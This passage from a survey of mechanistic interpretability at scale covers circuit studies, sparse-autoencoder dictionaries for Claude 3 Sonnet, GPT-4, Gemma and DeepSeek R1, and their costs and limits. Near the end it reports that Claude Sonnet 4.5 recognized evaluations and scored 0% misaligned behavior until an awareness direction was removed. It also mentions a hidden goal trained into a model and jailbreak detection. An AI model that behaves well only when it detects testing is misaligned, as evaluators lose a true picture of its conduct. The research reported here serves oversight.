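Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2 small, but the explanation of its behavior is shallower. The study reaches level 2 of the evidence scale because patching the 45 components changes the answer as predicted. It reaches level 3 only for the last few steps. Wang and colleagues had traced their circuit back to the repeated name and run it with every other head overwritten. Lieberum and colleagues did not test a whole circuit this way or search for missing parts. In both studies, the description of the algorithm fit ordinary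 prompts but failed on altered ones.

Outsiders could not check the result directly because DeepMind has not released Chinchilla's parameters. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied the same behavior in three open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Again, a few heads were responsible for most of the behavior. In Olmo 7B, one head in layer 24 supplied most of the information about which letter to give. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B and the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, at first favored A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only in late layers. Chinchilla's trouble with random letters may have a similar cause.

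Lieberum and colleagues focused on the final token, where the model gives its answer. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examined earlier positions in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Right after the last option, a probe could tell which position in the list held the winning answer, but the letter became readable only near the end of the prompt. This suggests that the models choose an answer first and look up its letter afterward. However, patching the information at the earlier point hardly changed the output, so the evidence for an early choice is mostly level 1.

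### A hand-written algorithm tested on Alpaca 7B

Two months before the Chinchilla study, Wu, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They wrote down algorithms the model might be using and tested each one, instead of searching for important components and then interpreting them.

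The task was to say yes if a price falls between two bounds and no otherwise. Alpaca got it right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms:

- check whether the price is above the lower bound, and leave the rest to the final step;
- check it against each bound separately, then combine the two results;
- measure its distance from the midpoint of the range;
- store the whole range as a single item and compare the price with that.

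All four algorithms always give the right answer, so their outputs can't distinguish them, but they compute different things along the way. If the range is $3 to $8, for example, a price of $5 is above the lower bound and a price of $1 is not. If Alpaca stores the result of this check somewhere, then copying that part of its activations from the $1 prompt into the $5 prompt should change the answer from yes to no. Wu and colleagues made many such swaps and counted how often Alpaca's output matched the algorithm's prediction.

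The researchers did not know in advance where the result would be stored. Their method, Boundless DAS (distributed alignment search), learns a rotation of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream that places the result in a small block of the rotated numbers. It also learns the size of the block.

| Algorithm | Swaps that matched | Same test with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
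| Both bounds | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Distance from midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Whole range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms fit well, but the other two scored barely above their baselines. The stored results took up only 5% to 10% of the representation. The match held at 0.95 when the researchers changed the price range, and at 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False".

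These transfer tests matter because the rotation has 16.8 million learned parameters, about a seventh as many as all of GPT-2 small, and a tool this flexible can find meaningless patterns. When the researchers applied it to a LLaMA-7B with random parameters, which cannot do the task, it reached a match of up to 0.69, about the score from always giving the most common answer. The match fell to zero on the transfer tests. Wu and colleagues expected very large models to be more prone to such accidental matches, so the same evidence may be weaker for a larger model.

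Lieberum and colleagues contrasted their method, singular value decomposition, with Boundless DAS. Singular value decomposition doesn't use the researchers' hypothesis, so it is less likely to produce a spurious fit but more likely to miss something real. Boundless DAS can test only algorithms that someone has thought of, and it doesn't identify the heads and MLPs that do the comparing. Its result for Alpaca is strong level 2 evidence with an explicit algorithm, while the Chinchilla study has a partial list of parts and no exact algorithm. In *MIB*, DAS was the best method for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

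### Does size make circuits harder to find?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that most circuit studies still use small models, and cites the Chinchilla study as one of the few, limited demonstrations on larger ones. The studies that deliberately vary model size stop at about 7 billion parameters, so they show whether difficulty rises steadily up to that size but can't test the warning in *Not All Attention Is Equal* about models above 70 billion.

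*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger models are easier to understand, as some researchers had hoped because a bigger network has room to give each feature its own unit. The study covered nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters. People saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more, giving more than 130,000 answers in total. They were right about 80% of the time when the examples were real photographs, against 50% for guessing. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and training on 400 million images instead of one million didn't help.

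The 80% score was also inflated because the test images were those that activated the unit most strongly or most weakly. In two of the models, scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, so people had understood only part of what the units respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six newer vision models and found no significant link between performance and how readable their features were. However, the correlations for image classification were between −0.48 and −0.60, and a comparison of six models could easily miss a real negative link of that size. Both studies concern single units or features, and a model with readable units could still have circuits that are hard to trace.

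*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* examined circuits in Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It covered four simple tasks, including the choice between two names that Wang and colleagues studied. For each task, the researchers found the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. On the name task, the models from 160 million parameters up used much the same algorithm, with name movers and S-inhibition heads like those in GPT-2 small. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and the number of circuit components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the tasks.

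Findings from a small model may carry over to a larger one, at least within a family, though more parts are involved in the larger model. The researchers chose tasks that small models can do and cautioned that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms. They also left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much compute.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (May 2026) used a different measure of difficulty, which is how many attention heads researchers must remove, starting with the most important, to cut a model's performance on a task by 80%. A low number means the circuit is concentrated in a few heads. The Pythia models use multi-head attention, and the Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention.

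| Model | Choosing a name | Continuing a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 (no working circuit) | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model size has no consistent effect on how concentrated the circuits are within either family, but even Qwen2.5 7B has more concentrated circuits than Pythia 1.4B on every task. If attention design is the reason, the finding could apply widely, since most leading models now use grouped-query attention or something like it.

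Part of the gap may come from the counting method. Each shared set of keys and values in these Qwen models serves six or seven heads, so disabling one set disrupts all of them. A behavior can also depend on a few heads without being clearly explained. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the very first layer, where damage could upset almost everything the model does later. Removing random middle-layer heads as a control did no harm, but this does not rule out general damage from removing the first-layer head. The two families also differ in training data and in how they split text into tokens. Sohan Venkatesh, who wrote the study, acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention design would take matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

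## Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, 2024

The studies of GPT-2 small and Chinchilla began with a behavior and looked for the heads and MLPs that produce it. In work published in May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI instead began with the activations at one layer of a commercial model. Each company trained a second network to list the concepts present at that layer. The list, called a dictionary, had up to 34 million entries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

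### Why researchers left neurons aside

The simplest dictionary would have one entry per neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, though 2026 work on large open-weight models has challenged the idea that superposition is a reason to give up on neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a network small enough to draw in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained it to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

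Overlapping directions cause interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbors. If features are rare, they are seldom active together, and the network can filter out the weak false signals. Large networks have much more room for overlapping features than a two-dimensional space does, because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A single neuron then responds to every feature whose direction points partly along that neuron's axis, even if the features are unrelated.

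Elhage and colleagues studied tiny networks trained on synthetic data and called it "very unclear" what carries over to real models. If real models store features the way these networks did, their features are still directions, and only a few are active at any moment. Researchers can use that sparsity to look for them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation vector x and approximately reconstructs it from only a few entries in its dictionary.

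The encoder computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where eᵢ and cᵢ are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The strengths form the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's learned direction dᵢ and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where b is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the average, over many tokens, of

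loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the active features. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| because the SAE could otherwise avoid it by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without increasing the reconstruction error.

In a small example, an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions, c and b are zero, and λ is 0.2. If only A is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2 for A and −1 for each of the others, and the ReLU turns both −1s into zero, as the first row of the table shows. The next two rows show other codes for the same activation, and the last row shows the encoder's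 output when A and B are both present with strength 2.

| Activation | Strengths of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (2, 0) | 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 0) | 1.9, 0, 0 | (1.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

The code 3, 1, 1 also reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the penalty rules it out, which is why the SAE tends to find one feature where one is enough. The penalty also favors 1.9 over the true strength of 2. This bias, called shrinkage, makes an SAE systematically underestimate how active its features are. In the last row, the two features interfere and the encoder measures each at half strength. The method therefore depends on few features being active at once.

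### 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer in 2023. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported applying them to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model, released that March. Anthropic compared scaling up to a commercial model with going "from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn-V". The researchers withheld the model's size for safety and competitive reasons.

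They trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer only. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer and so cheaper to work with, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract features. They trained three dictionaries on text:

| Features in dictionary | Share that were dead | Features in use | Features for "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
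| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

A dead feature is one that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because the count depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

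On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations. That is, the squared error was at most 35% of what it would be if the SAE always output the average activation.

One feature in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures, though the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Few features matched a neuron. For 82% of the features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used the explanations to predict new activations. It did significantly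 better on the features.

To check that the bridge feature represented the bridge, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating texts from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched the label well, but weaker ones often came from texts about other landmarks or related places. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, so a name based on the strongest examples gives false reassurance. Templeton and colleagues had, in effect, already answered this by arguing that the strongest activations affect the output most. They also had trouble measuring the opposite error, how often a feature is inactive when its concept is present.

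### Steering with the bridge

Templeton and colleagues then held a feature at a chosen value while Claude ran and compared Claude's answers with its usual ones. Changing features and observing the output in this way is the test for level 2 of the evidence scale.

- With the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.
- With the code-error feature at three times its maximum, Claude predicted an error message for correct code. At minus five times its maximum, it predicted the output that buggy code would have given without the bug.
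- With a feature for addition at five times its maximum, Claude answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explained that the function adds its inputs.

Claude also gives a false answer by default when a user asks it to forget a word. It agrees, although it cannot forget anything in its context. A feature for inner conflict was active just before this answer. When the researchers raised that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

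These effects fit the labels, which the researchers had chosen only by looking at which texts activate the features. This is good evidence that the directions carry those meanings. However, values of five or ten times the maximum never occur in normal use, so these effects show what a direction can make the model do, but much less about how the model uses it at ordinary strength. Templeton and colleagues also found features for deception, bias and dangerous content, but wrote that their work did not show that any of them were useful for safety.

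### What the dictionary left out

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The other boroughs were probably too rare in the training data. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once its frequency in the training data exceeded roughly one over the number of features in use. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion features in use, around 80 times as many as the largest one had. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own, since several general features together can pick out a specific thing.

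Templeton and colleagues thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short, even for the one layer. They also expected that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training Claude had. SAEs take so much compute because the encoder and decoder each need one parameter for every pairing of a feature with a number in the residual stream. The largest model in the induction-heads study has 13 billion parameters and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, so an SAE with 34 million features for that model would have about 340 billion parameters. Compute also limits the dictionaries that outsiders can build for open-weight models.

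They also couldn't tell how close they were to a correct answer. An SAE minimizes error and total strength because these are easy to measure, and nobody has a list of true features to compare the result with.

### 16 million features in GPT-4

Two weeks later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reported a dictionary for GPT-4. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model, using 40 billion tokens in passages of only 64 tokens each. They conceded that such short passages might miss GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

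Their main change was to replace the penalty with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. The researchers therefore choose the number of active features directly, and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Without a penalty on strength, there is no shrinkage, so in the example above the code 2, 0, 0 would have a lower loss than 1.9, 0, 0.

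OpenAI's researchers also reduced the number of dead features. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in some of their SAEs died. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss term that trains dead features to model the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the features in the 16-million dictionary were dead, which left more working features than Anthropic's 34-million dictionary had.

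These improvements let them measure how the error changes with size. For SAEs on GPT-4 with n features, k of them active on each token, Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k),

where L is the share of variance left unexplained. With k at 128, ten times as many features cuts the first term by about 40%. The second term doesn't depend on n at all, and at k = 128 it is 0.18. A 16-million dictionary would then leave about 23% of the variance unexplained, and even an infinitely large one would leave 18%. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor. One explanation they considered is that part of the activations is unstructured noise, which no list of features can compress.

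With k fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. A method that works on today's largest model may therefore need disproportionately more compute on the next one.

Features can be hard to interpret even when error is low. Gao and colleagues found that many activations of randomly chosen features, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single concept. They also showed that a label can score well on an automatic test even when it is too broad. For example, one feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers all of those cases and earns a high score, but it also covers many sentences where the feature does not fire.

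### Putting the reconstruction back

Variance explained treats every part of the activation as equally important, but the model may depend heavily on a part that varies little. A more relevant test is to put the reconstruction back into the model:

1. Run the model on ordinary text up to the layer in question.
2. Replace the activations there with the SAE's reconstruction.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and measure the loss on the next token.

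The common way to report the result is loss recovered:

loss recovered = (Z − R) / (Z − M),

where M is the intact model's loss, R its loss with the reconstruction, and Z its loss when the activations at that layer are all zero. For GPT-4 the figure was 98.2%.

The percentage of loss recovered is misleading because its baseline is a model with a zeroed residual stream, which is useless. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.00 and the zeroed one 12.00. A reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.18 recovers 98.2%, which sounds almost perfect but doesn't show how bad an increase of 0.18 is. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* calls loss recovered the worse of the two common metrics (the other is the raw loss) because readers can't judge it without knowing the original loss and the baseline.

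Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as a model whose activations at a single layer had been replaced with the dictionary's reconstruction. For GPT-4 with the 16-million-feature dictionary, this was 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

The two figures differ so much because most of a language model's improvement in loss comes from easy things. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay on what counts as an explanation, points out that a simple model that predicts the next word from the last few recovers most of this improvement. Grammar, common phrases and spelling account for much of the rest. The small remaining share separates a frontier model from a mediocre one, and it includes most of what people want to understand.

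*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Nanda and skeptics of the field, made this argument before either dictionary appeared. One skeptic observed that GPT-2 small achieves most of GPT-4's performance gain over a model with its activations set to their average. Another estimated, while warning that the numbers needed checking, that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's gain over simple word statistics would only match GPT-3.5's performance. If so, an explanation could score 90% without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessors.

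Nanda agreed that this point was compelling but doubted that explanations need to reach 99%. He thought the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from a few places where one model is right and the other is wrong, so an explanation might capture those specifically. He also argued that any replacement disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the quality of the explanation. This second objection weakens the 10% figure somewhat, since some of the damage may come from feeding later layers vectors slightly different from any in training. Supporting the first objection would require evidence that the features capture those particular places, which an average loss cannot provide.

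The 10% figure is also generous in that it measures what the reconstruction preserves, whether or not anyone can interpret the features in it. Gao and colleagues ran a stricter test on GPT-2 small, replacing each feature's actual strength with the strength that a simple text pattern predicted. The result explained more of the model than statistics on pairs of adjacent words would, but those statistics are a weak baseline.

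### Concepts without a traced behavior

On the evidence scale, the GPT-4 study is mostly at level 1. It found features in the activations and tested the reconstruction as a whole, but it measured the effects of deleting individual features in detail only on GPT-2 small. The Claude study reaches level 2 for the features its researchers steered, a tiny fraction of the millions in the dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues came closest to tracing a behavior with the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Claude answers "Sacramento", which takes several steps: Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, Los Angeles is in California, and California's capital is Sacramento. To find the features responsible, the researchers used the gradient to estimate each feature's effect on the gap between the scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany". They then set each active feature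 to zero in turn and measured the actual effect.

The five features with the largest effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers and California features would have been easy to miss by looking only at the strongest activations, where they ranked 70th and 97th. When the researchers asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered but the California and Los Angeles ones had little effect, as one would expect if Claude uses each feature for the step its label suggests.

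The result shows that intermediate concepts are present and affect the answer. All five features are in the same layer, so it doesn't show the order of the steps. It also doesn't show how the Bryant feature leads to the California one, or which attention heads and MLPs are involved. The researchers called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison words, the method found features related to trivia questions or places in general, and on some prompts it found only features of the input or the output.

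The two studies almost certainly set a new size record, but with weaker evidence than the work on GPT-2 small and Chinchilla, which had traced at least some of the steps to an answer. For Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, researchers had a long list of concepts, a few of which they could use to change the output, but they could not explain how either model produces any particular behavior. A dictionary does cover far more than the earlier methods, because it applies to any text, while they explained one narrow task at a time. Templeton and colleagues saw circuits made of features as the next step.

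### What dictionaries turned out to be good for

The 2024 studies judged dictionaries mainly by reconstruction error, sparsity and whether the features looked meaningful. In 2025 researchers began to ask whether the dictionaries help with tasks that matter outside interpretability research. The most influential test came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put much of its effort into SAEs.

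In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described an attempt to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, which they train on the model's activations using labeled examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data, so the team expected it to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, including new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful.

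| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the full activations | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| Best single SAE feature | Did not even fit the training data |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on familiar prompts, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts |

More SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The last row is the most informative because its probe was the same kind as the first row's and differed only in its input. The comparison shows that the SAE lost information about harmful intent when it compressed the activations. It is less clear why no small set of features captured the concept. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE correctly omitted it, or the SAE may have failed to learn a concept that Gemma does represent.

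Smith and colleagues found SAE features useful for spotting flaws in their data, such as differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts. They fixed these flaws before comparing the methods, which helped the ordinary probes. Even so, they stopped prioritizing fundamental research on SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They stressed that they would not have changed course because of their own result alone, but other groups had reported similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

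Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAE probes did not beat simple baselines, and that ordinary methods could also find many of the same flaws in data. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. That would limit the significance of the smooth scaling laws of 2024, which show that bigger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but not that they are more useful for other purposes.

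Templeton and colleagues had found their features better for steering than simpler directions. But they had built those directions from the same few examples they used to find the features, and they wrote that the advantage might not hold in practice. It did not hold in at least one important case, Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

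Google DeepMind now sees SAEs as a tool for finding things nobody thought to look for. SAEs have helped researchers uncover a goal that others had hidden in a model through training, and find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing. When researchers already know what they are looking for, a labeled dataset and a simple probe usually work better. The team also reported that dictionary error shows no sign of going away, and that they had never worked out how much error would be acceptable.

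## The cost of reaching larger models: Gemma Scope and Kimi K2 Thinking

Outsiders cannot compare the cost of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 with the cost of the models themselves, because the models' sizes and training budgets are secret. They can make this comparison for open-weight models. Google DeepMind has built dictionaries for its own open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and Goodfire, an interpretability startup, has built them for models of 671 billion and one trillion parameters.

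### From text to labeled features

The work has four steps, each with its own cost.

1. Run a large body of text through the model. The cost per token depends on how many parameters the model uses for it.
2. Save the activations at the chosen layers. The space needed is the number of tokens times the number of layers times the width of the residual stream.
3. Train a dictionary on each layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder has about 2 × width × features parameters.
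4. Label the features, usually by showing another language model some passages that activate each one.

Researchers call the first two steps activation harvesting. Only the first depends directly on the model's parameter count. The residual stream widens slowly as models grow. DeepSeek R1 has about 75 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, but its residual stream is only twice as wide. Training a dictionary of a given size on one layer of R1 therefore takes about twice as much compute per token.

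### Gemma Scope

In July 2024 Google DeepMind released a set of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the group built them. Lieberum had also led the Chinchilla study. Most earlier dictionaries for modern models covered a single layer, but the group wanted to cover every layer because researchers need all of them to trace a circuit.

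Gemma Scope trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For Gemma 2 27B, it covered only the residual stream, at three of the 46 layers. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The 400 SAEs have over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Anthropic had trained a single SAE with about as many features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

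The group trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single place in the model fill about 110 terabytes, and the group stored about 22,500 terabytes in total. Keeping activations for 10 to 100 days still typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again. The group also stored them so that it could retrain dictionaries with different settings.

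A sparse autoencoder needs so little computation that reading its training data from disk can take longer than the arithmetic. Training one on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than a gibibyte per second, so Gemma Scope used servers that read each batch once and shared it among several training jobs. An autoencoder with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPU chips, or about a day for 8 billion tokens.

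Lieberum and colleagues put Gemma Scope's total compute at more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters (P) and 300 billion training tokens (D), the formula C ≈ 6PD gives about 3 × 10²³ operations, which puts Gemma Scope at 6 × 10²² or more. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the total as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. That comparison leaves out the compute for generating distillation labels, which are another model's outputs that Gemma learned to imitate.

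Templeton and colleagues expected finding all the features in all of Claude's layers to take much more compute than training Claude. Gemma Scope covered all the layers of two models with much less compute, but its dictionaries are small, and Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged that SAEs miss some features that wider ones capture. The dictionaries also leave some of the variance in activations unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured two of them, each with 16,000 features, at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. One left 23% of the variance unexplained with about 38 features active per token, and the other left 19% with about 76.

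The labeling step covered only a sample. Gemma Scope reprinted results from an earlier study in which people and a language model judged features from three layers of Gemma 2 9B. It also found that dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B, when inserted into the chat version, raised its loss almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat version itself. Developers who release a new chat version of a model may therefore not need to train new dictionaries.

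### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released a successor for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025. It covers five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. The largest model is nominally the same size as before, but the dictionaries now cover all 62 of its layers.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports storing about 110 petabytes, five times as much as for the first release, and training over a trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind did not publish the compute as a share of Gemma 3's training compute or the total number of dictionaries, but the number per layer can be worked out from the team's forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Each layer has SAEs in three places and two kinds of transcoder, and each of these five comes in two widths and two levels of sparsity, which makes 20 dictionaries. For the 27-billion-parameter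 model, that is 1,240 dictionaries for the base version and another 1,240 for the chat version.

A transcoder is a second network that imitates an MLP layer's computation using sparse features. Unlike an SAE, it shows how the MLP turns some concepts into others, which researchers need to know to trace a model's steps. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers. Because these have parameters for every pair of layers, their size grows with the square of the model's depth. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and the one-billion-parameter model has 26, so the larger one has almost six times as many pairs, and its activation vectors are also longer.

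The group reduced the computation required by starting from dictionaries already trained on single layers and by using code that skips inactive features. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained crosscoders, a related tool that reconstructs activations at several layers at once, and used only four layers.

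McDougall and colleagues checked the features with a language model instead of human raters. The language model saw passages that activated a feature and passages that didn't, wrote an explanation, and then used it to sort a shuffled list of passages. Features that fire rarely tended to score higher. This test is practical for large dictionaries, but a good score may reveal little about the model being studied, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that such scores can be the same for trained and untrained networks.

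### DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters

Goodfire studied larger models but covered fewer layers. In January 2025 it released a dictionary for one layer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with as many parameters as Chinchilla. In April it released two dictionaries for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. One was trained on general reasoning text and the other on mathematics.

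The mathematics dictionary is tiny for such a large model. According to the configuration file of Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, it has 28,672 features, four times the 7,168 dimensions of R1's residual stream, and 128 features are active on each token. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 34 million features, more than a thousand times as many. The R1 dictionary has about 410 million parameters, 0.06% of R1's, whereas a million-feature dictionary in Gemma Scope has nearly twice as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B, the model it describes.

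In Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, the company reported features for behavior typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking from a failed approach. It also steered R1, for instance by strengthening a division feature while R1 worked out 1024 times 2. Two things surprised the researchers:

- Steering from the first word of the chain of thought failed. It worked only after R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", so the researchers guessed that R1 treats the opening almost as part of the prompt.
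- Turning some features up too far made R1 go back to its original behavior before its output became incoherent. The researchers guessed that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects course.

Goodfire had not systematically investigated either effect, and neither guess identifies a mechanism. The company also wrote that SAEs do not solve the overarching problem of mechanistic interpretability. Its model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*, explains that Goodfire uploaded databases of the passages that most strongly activate each feature because most independent researchers would find R1 difficult to run. Few people can therefore check a finding on R1 itself, even though anyone can download its parameters.

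### Kimi K2 Thinking, one trillion parameters

Kimi K2 Thinking is a reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Goodfire described its work on the model in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, listed on its blog under February 25, 2026. The post is the company's account of its own engineering and ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. Earlier that month, Goodfire had announced raising $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

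The researchers wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. The usual research method, attaching a small program to the layer to copy its output, is too slow for a model this large, so they modified SGLang, open-source inference software that companies use to answer many requests at once. Such software is fast partly because it joins tokens from unrelated requests into one batch, cuts long texts into chunks and splits the model across several GPUs, in this case eight. A raw copy of the activations would therefore mix up the documents.

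1. The server reads text that already exists, so it can process many tokens in parallel instead of generating them one at a time.
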